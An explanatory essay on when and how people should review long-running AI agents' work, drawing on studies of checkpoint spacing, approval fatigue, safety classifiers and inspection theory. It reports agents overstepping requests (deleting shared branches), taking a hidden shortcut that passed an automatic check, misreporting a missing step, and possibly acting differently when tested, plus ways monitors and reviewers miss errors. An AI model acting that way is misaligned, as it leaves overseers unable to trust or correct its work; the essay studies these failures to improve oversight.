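Some evidence supports this gloomier case. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They felt confident but missed silent defects, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would have exposed the particular fault. Repeating a generic check every hour won't fix that. Varying the checks would help more, such as counting the rows at one visit and comparing the total with last year's at the next.

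Supercomputer engineers mix quick, unreliable checks with thorough ones. Cavelan and colleagues describe a tool that catches about half of silent errors with almost no overhead, and work out when to add such checks between the thorough ones. By their formula, if a thorough check takes 20 minutes, one quick check halfway that catches half of the errors is worth adding only if it takes less than about 2.9 minutes. A person who has to return to the task can hardly check that fast, but a script that counts rows takes seconds. Their method still relies on a perfect check at the end of each interval, so it can't make up for a reviewer who never recognises the error.

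Checks can also interfere with good work. In *Cadence* (2026), a language model inspected a coding agent's work every 3, 5, 9 or 15 steps and gave it advice. On 155 tasks that the agent had failed by itself, it succeeded 24% of the time with advice every 3 steps and 14% of the time with advice every 15 steps. But on the 145 tasks it had solved by itself, more frequent advice led to fewer solutions. A human reviewer who makes an agent redo correct work has the same effect.

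### Estimating how often agents go wrong

All these formulas need an error rate. One way to get it is from METR's time horizons. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. Its 50% time horizon is then a half-life, $h$, and

$$\lambda = \frac{\ln 2}{h}$$

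Horizons are measured in human working time, so an agent with a twelve-hour horizon would make one fatal error in about 17 hours of human work. If it works ten times as fast as a person, it would make one in 104 minutes of running time, and if each check takes five minutes, the best interval between checks is 32 minutes. A faster agent makes no more errors per task, but its user has to come back sooner.

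Ord has since changed his mind and concluded that the risk of failure systematically declines as a task goes on, which would favour checkpoints near the start. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) quotes this conclusion but objects that comparing many different tasks can't show how the risk changes within one. Suppose half the tasks are hard, with a 50% chance of failure every hour, and half are easy, with a 10% chance. In the first hour, 30% of all runs fail. Most of the remaining runs are on easy tasks, so only 24% of them fail in the second hour, although the risk within each task hasn't changed.

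The two explanations lead to similar advice about when to check. A run that has passed a careful early check is more likely to be an easy one, so the user can wait longer before the next check. The difference matters when the user already knows that the task is hard, because if its risk is constant, an hour of good work doesn't justify a longer wait.

The kind of task also matters, and an error rate measured on one kind of work is a poor guide to another. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) tested nine models on sequences of different lengths and found that each added step cut the chance of success by about the same proportion. For every model, success fell fastest in a cipher task where one misapplied edit spoiled everything after it.

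Users can also refine their estimate of each step's success rate with experience, as Zhou and colleagues suggest. If an agent starts with the equivalent of seven successes in eight steps and then gets eight more right, its estimated error rate halves from 12.5% to 6.25%, and by the square-root rule the user can wait about 1.4 times as long between checkpoints. A mistake shortens the interval again, which would make even more sense if mistakes come in clusters, as Young had noticed with computer failures. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) raises the same question about coding agents. In its example, an agent first tried to read a file from the wrong location and later wrongly reported that a setup step was missing.

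### Placing the checks

When the steps of a task are all alike, the number of checkpoints matters more than their exact positions. Zhou and colleagues simulated thousands of runs with randomly placed checkpoints and found that having too few or too many made runs take longer, but the best random policy took only slightly longer than their optimised schedule. Placement matters more when some steps are riskier than others. With success rates of 90% for the first five steps, 75% for the next four and 95% for the last seven, the optimised schedule placed checkpoints closer together around the four riskiest steps. When late confirmations took longer than early ones, it spaced the later checkpoints further apart.

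Checkpoints very close together add little. *RippleCP* (2026) measured this for saved states in coding agents, which let an agent resume without repeating earlier work. The first saved state cut task completion time by 100 seconds. Adding another just one step later saved no more time and added about a second. Similarly, a reviewer who has just confirmed step 12 learns little by returning at step 13, unless that step is risky.

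*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a survey of 86 deployed systems, 68% of which run for at most ten steps before a person intervenes. Software can also schedule checkpoints by how much the agent has worked rather than by how many hours have passed. In the review procedure that Sun and colleagues built for Codex, the agent reviews its own results after 10 tool calls or 5 minutes of execution, not counting time spent idle or waiting for the user. Excluding that time makes sense because a finished run produces no new errors while it waits.

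A checkpoint that stops the agent also delays the result while the agent waits for a reviewer. If the hospital run takes ten hours and pauses for approval at midnight, it makes no progress until the analyst arrives at nine, and the forecast isn't ready until the afternoon. A formula that counts only the time spent checking and redoing work would leave out those nine hours. The agent could continue without approval, but it would be building on work the analyst might reject.

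*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises teams to place checkpoints along the paths that led earlier runs to fail, at points where a person can still change the outcome. In the hospital run, one such point is step 12, soon after the agent has cleaned the data. At a minute and a half per step, the agent gets there about 18 minutes after the analyst starts the run. If the analyst stayed until then to compare the record counts before and after cleaning, they would notice the missing 2,000 patients while the question was still fresh in their mind, and the agent could work through the night on the full table.

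## Which events should trigger a checkpoint, and do people still read the requests?

The analyst could only place a checkpoint right after the data cleaning if they knew in advance that cleaning was risky. An agent can instead stop whenever a particular kind of event occurs. Applied to the overnight run, five such triggers would work as follows:

| Trigger | When the hospital run would stop | Would the analyst learn of the deletion? |
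|---|---|---|
| Approval of the plan | Before step 1 | Only if the plan says what happens to incomplete records |
| Irreversible or outward-facing action | Before the agent mails the forecast | Not from the request, which is about an email |
| Ambiguity in the request | Before step 12, if the agent notices that it has a choice | Yes, if it asks |
| Low confidence | When the agent doubts a step | Not if it regards the deletion as routine |
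| Departure from the plan | At step 12, if the plan was to use every record | Not if the plan said "clean the data" |

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined the controls in 21 agent products as of April 2026, including Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. Fifteen asked users to approve actions during a run, 16 let users limit what the agent could access, and 14 let them write rules for it. None used a second model to check each action against the user's request, although Claude Code and Codex now have something close to this.

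### Approving the plan

People are still at their desks when they approve a plan, so the agent hardly has to wait and they remember the request. They can reject a bad approach before the agent builds anything on it, but they can't catch what the plan leaves out.

People may also miss problems in a request. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used an agent for six everyday tasks in a simulation. Three of the agent's plans were flawed. Among participants who couldn't edit the plans, between 79% and 97% trusted a flawed plan to give the right outcome, depending on the task and group.

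Others could edit the plan first. For the groups in which the agent then worked alone, the results were:

| Task | Original plan | Plan quality (1–5), unedited → editable | Correct outcomes, unedited → editable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 2.0 → 2.3 | 0% → 10% |
| Pay a credit card | Flawed | 3.0 → 2.9 | 78% → 66% |
| Book a TV repair | Flawed | 3.0 → 2.7 | 44% → 36% |
| Set alarms | Good | 5.0 → 4.3 | 95% → 75% |
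| Book flights | Good | 5.0 → 4.6 | 98% → 92% |
| Plan a trip | Good | 5.0 → 4.7 | 6% → 3% |

Editing helped with the currency task, where the plan had combined two transactions into one step and the agent carried out only one. Editing made good plans worse, and the drop in correct outcomes was statistically reliable for the alarm task. Plan approval can't catch mistakes the agent makes while carrying out the plan. In the trip task, the plan was fine, but the agent usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. When people could correct its actions during the run, the success rate rose from 6% to 23%.

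The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is far weaker than current models, and participants had to learn a strict format for plans, so some of the damage from editing may not occur elsewhere. Letting people only accept or reject a plan would also avoid that damage. The misplaced trust is more likely to persist, since Grunde-McLaughlin's participants also accepted wrong answers because the agent's process looked sensible.

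Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, seem to look at plans. They reject 39% of plans but only 3% of requests to approve a single action, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users may reject a plan because they found an error or because seeing it changed their minds about what they want.

### Actions that nobody can undo

Pausing for approval before irreversible or outward-facing actions limits the damage an error can do, even if nobody has found the error. It would also cause few interruptions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that 0.8% of agents' actions are irreversible, which would mean about three requests in a run of 400 actions. That estimate comes from a model's judgment of nearly a million individual actions, without the context of the rest of each run.

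Claude Code's "auto mode" uses a classifier, a second model that allows or blocks actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that reading files and editing them inside the project folder need no check. Most other actions, such as running commands, go to the classifier. It sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. In one example, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" and the agent tried to delete branches on a shared server. Auto mode would block this because the user may have meant only the local copies.

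The classifier would probably allow the hospital deletion. It looks for dangerous actions, and deleting incomplete records from a working copy is bad statistics but not dangerous, since the original table still exists and no data leaves the analyst's computer. A checkpoint before the email would come 388 steps later, and the analyst would probably check the recipient and the attachment rather than the number of patients.

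### Ambiguity, doubt and changes of plan

An agent that asks about an unclear request can get information that isn't in its files. Wang and colleagues cite research in which allowing agents to ask for clarification improved task success by up to 74%. Anthropic found that during the hardest tasks, Claude Code's pauses to ask the user a question outnumber the user's interruptions by more than two to one.

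But an agent can ask only about choices it recognises as choices. Triggering a checkpoint on low confidence has the same weakness, because it misses errors the agent makes confidently. Software can more easily detect when an agent is stuck. For example, auto mode goes back to asking the user after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session.

A checkpoint at every departure from the plan would catch an agent that quietly changes its method, but it would also produce many requests. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also found that departures didn't predict later changes to the code. The trigger may work better if it covers only a few commitments, such as using all 10,000 records.

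### 134 reviews by an artificial engineer

*MarkovSim* (Lei, Chen and Zhang, 2026) combines several of these triggers in a system that builds engineering simulations, for example of how a loaded beam bends. The agent first asks about missing information, then has an engineer approve its plan. During the run, it stops if it is uncertain, faces a consequential decision, or has failed at a step too many times. If the plan doesn't work, the agent revises it with the engineer.

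The system solved six test problems three times each. Over these 18 runs, it asked for 134 reviews, of which 107 (79.9%) ended in approval and 27 in a correction. All 27 corrections were about what the model was supposed to represent, such as the direction of a load, rather than how to operate the software. If each review took a person five minutes, they would spend about 25 minutes per correction, which is worthwhile if a correction saves hours of work.

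However, the "proxy engineer" that reviewed the work was an AI agent. It ran on Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model than the Claude Sonnet 4.5 whose work it reviewed, and another agent checked its replies. Its role was, in effect, to reply with either an approval or a correction "at the level of intent", so the finding about the 27 corrections partly reflects how that role was defined. It also started afresh at every checkpoint, so it couldn't get tired of the requests, and it was always available to answer them.

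The experiment therefore shows where a tireless reviewer finds something to correct, but not whether a person would find it. Even this reviewer approved a result with the wrong sign, which made one run fail. Lei and colleagues also didn't run the system without reviews, so it is unclear how many of the 16 successful runs needed them. One problem needed no corrections in three runs, while another needed three or four in every run.

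### The fiftieth request

Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked users to approve each command or file change. Anthropic first reported that users approved 93% of these requests, and later reported 97%. These figures don't prove that people had stopped reading, since a careful user would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything was harmless.

Anthropic tested this more directly with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through a coding session, the software asked them to approve a clearly dangerous command, which it would never run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

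The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so developers might be more careful with their own databases. The drop from 17% to 5% may also partly reflect which testers reached the later requests, if people who click quickly see more of them. Anthropic was also justifying a change to its product. But even if developers caught four times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still miss almost half.

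Anthropic has since made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes a similar feature in OpenAI's Codex, Auto-review, which passes such approvals to a separate reviewing agent. These reviewers also miss things. Anthropic's classifier let through 17% of 52 real actions that overstepped the agent's instructions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

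### Complacent, or watching differently?

Experienced users of Claude Code approve fewer actions individually. New users let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, a share that passes 40% after roughly 750 sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. But experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

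People may grow complacent and stop checking because nothing bad has happened in their first few hundred sessions. Anthropic instead thinks users switch from approving every step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. Someone who has already approved each step has little reason to interrupt, so a higher interruption rate fits Anthropic's explanation. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. This suggests that at least some of the staff's growing trust was justified.

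The data can't settle the question because they don't show how many errors either group missed. People unhappy with the agent may also have left before their 750th session, which would make experienced users look more trusting even if nobody's habits had changed.

Anthropic's interpretation also depends on the user being present. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and the 99.9th percentile was about 45 minutes in early January 2026. A developer can watch and interrupt a 45-second turn, but the hospital analyst can't interrupt anything after going home. If experienced users stop approving individual actions because they are good at monitoring the agent, they have neither safeguard when they leave it running overnight.

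### More approvals, fewer comments, longer waits

Reviewers of finished code also approve more of it as they gain experience. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents, 11,429 reviews in all. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second. Requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%, and most of the remaining reviews were comments without a verdict. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between the first and last tenths of the reviews, ordered by the reviewer's experience.

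Yu and colleagues think habituation fits this pattern best, because reviewers who had merely learned to trust the agents would approve more but still inspect the code just as closely. That argument is weak, because a reviewer who reads just as carefully but finds fewer faults will also write fewer comments. Two other findings support habituation better. If the agents had simply improved, approval would have risen with the calendar date, but it rose with a reviewer's experience instead. And approval of code written by people in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June. But each reviewer's experience grows as the months pass, so its effect is hard to separate from that of the date, and the researchers had no measure of the code's quality.

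Their data also include actual review delays, which most of the studies on attention lack. The median time from opening a pull request to reviewing it grew from 3.9 hours to 13.5. This may reflect a backlog, or a change in when agents submitted their work. The correlation between wait time and approval was only 0.08 and not statistically significant. The data therefore give no clear sign that waiting made reviewers more lenient, though approval rates don't measure whether they missed more errors.

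### A button without the means to use it

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a primer published by the research institute Data & Society in July 2026, Passi and Singh argue that companies rely on users as a safety mechanism without giving them what they need to do the job. To intervene in time, a user must know what the agent can and can't do, see enough of its actions, and have real control over it. A confirmation prompt is much easier to build than a usable account of the agent's work, so products tend to let users approve actions without helping them understand those actions. Passi and Singh call such oversight "nominal" and warn that users can become "moral crumple zones", people blamed for failures they had little power to prevent.

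Their main example comes from a biology laboratory, where an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It was supposed to compute averages for each fly and then for the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. That fly moved at close to the average speed, so the result passed the laboratory's automatic check. The scientists discovered the shortcut only when they examined the agent's steps. An approval request that showed only the final numbers would not have revealed it.

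The primer's four conditions for oversight are a framework based on fieldwork, and Passi and Singh didn't measure how much each one improves error detection. Their argument may explain the poor results of the testers, who had to judge commands in a project they barely knew. It also suggests that asking less often won't be enough. Passi and Singh want builders to make results traceable to the steps behind them, and employers to give reviewers time, training and the authority to stop a run. If the hospital only tells the analyst to approve the forecast by nine, the analyst can be blamed for a bad forecast, but a bad forecast is no less likely.

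### When nobody answers

A checkpoint can lengthen the delay, as it did when the hospital run paused at midnight. The user guide *Annoyed by Claude Code permission prompts?* describes starting a long task, leaving, and returning ten minutes later to find the agent stopped at its first unfamiliar command, waiting for approval.

Developers have found several ways to avoid waiting for approval. When Claude Code runs unattended, it refuses actions that need approval unless the user has allowed them in advance, according to Anthropic's documentation. In auto mode, an agent whose action is blocked looks for a safer approach and continues. If it reaches the limit on blocked actions and nobody is available to ask, the software ends the run.

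When a choice is reversible, the agent may lose no time by continuing instead of stopping to ask. Suppose the hospital agent starts at 6:00 p.m., needs ten hours, and reaches the incomplete records after 18 minutes. If it stops to ask and the analyst answers at 9:00 the next morning, it finishes at 6:42 that evening. If it guesses and continues, it finishes at 4:00 a.m. If the guess is wrong, the analyst can correct it at 9:00 a.m. and the agent can redo the work from that point, again finishing at 6:42 p.m.

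So guessing never makes the agent finish later than waiting would, as long as the analyst notices the guess at nine. But the analyst may see a finished forecast and approve it without noticing. An agent that continues should therefore put the open question at the top of its self-report and save its work at the point where the question arose, so that it can redo the rest if the guess was wrong. Actions that can't be undone, such as mailing the forecast, have to wait for the analyst.

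Asking before the user leaves is better still. When someone asked MarkovSim to model a cube under compression, it raised seven points, including the cube's size and material, before building anything. The hospital agent could likewise scan the table for gaps and ask about them at two minutes past six.

### Fixed appointments or surprise inspections

All these triggers miss errors that neither the agent nor its software recognises as a reason to stop, so some reviews should happen even when nothing triggers them. The cost model for spacing checkpoints assumes regular intervals, but reviews could also be unannounced, as restaurant inspections often are.

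Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020), in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, worked out when random inspections are better and when periodic reviews are. In their model, a firm's quality is either high or low and changes at random, but more effort makes high quality more likely. The firm earns more when the public believes its quality is high, and effort costs it money. A regulator can pay for an inspection, which reveals the true quality to everyone. The regulator commits to an inspection policy in advance and wants the firm to make full effort at all times.

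Suppose the firm does so. Let $\bar a$ be the long-run share of time that its quality is then high, $\lambda$ the rate at which quality can change, and $x_0$ the result of the last inspection (1 for high, 0 for low). After a time $t$, the probability that quality is high is

$$x_t = \bar a + (x_0 - \bar a)e^{-\lambda t}$$

With $\bar a$ at 0.8 and $\lambda$ at 0.5 per week, a firm that has just passed has a 92% chance of still being good after one week and 83% after four. The regulator would learn almost nothing by inspecting it again the next day. If information matters most, the regulator should wait until the firm's condition is uncertain enough to be worth checking, so periodic reviews are best.

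But a firm that knows the date can relax after one inspection and make an effort just before the next. If effort is the main concern, inspections should be random and equally likely at every moment, however long ago the last one was. When both matter, the best policy starts with a fixed period without inspections. The regulator then inspects some firms immediately and the rest at random times.

A reviewer has no reason to surprise an AI agent that doesn't care about its reputation and doesn't slacken after a check. Periodic reviews then look better, and a person can plan to be at their desk for them. Random checks make more sense if an agent behaves differently when it expects scrutiny, which is a real concern because GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor. Honest reporting could reduce the need for surprise. In a related model, *Relational enforcement*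 (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021) found that periodic inspections are best when the inspected party has to be encouraged both to comply and to disclose its own lapses.

Two of Varas and colleagues' assumptions fit delegated work poorly. In their model, inspections always reveal the truth, but Grunde-McLaughlin's reviewers caught only about half of the wrong answers. The model also assumes that the regulator's uncertainty levels off, so waiting longer eventually does little further harm, as in Sheridan and Rouse's task. A random schedule that happens to leave a long gap could therefore do the hospital much more harm than it would do their regulator.
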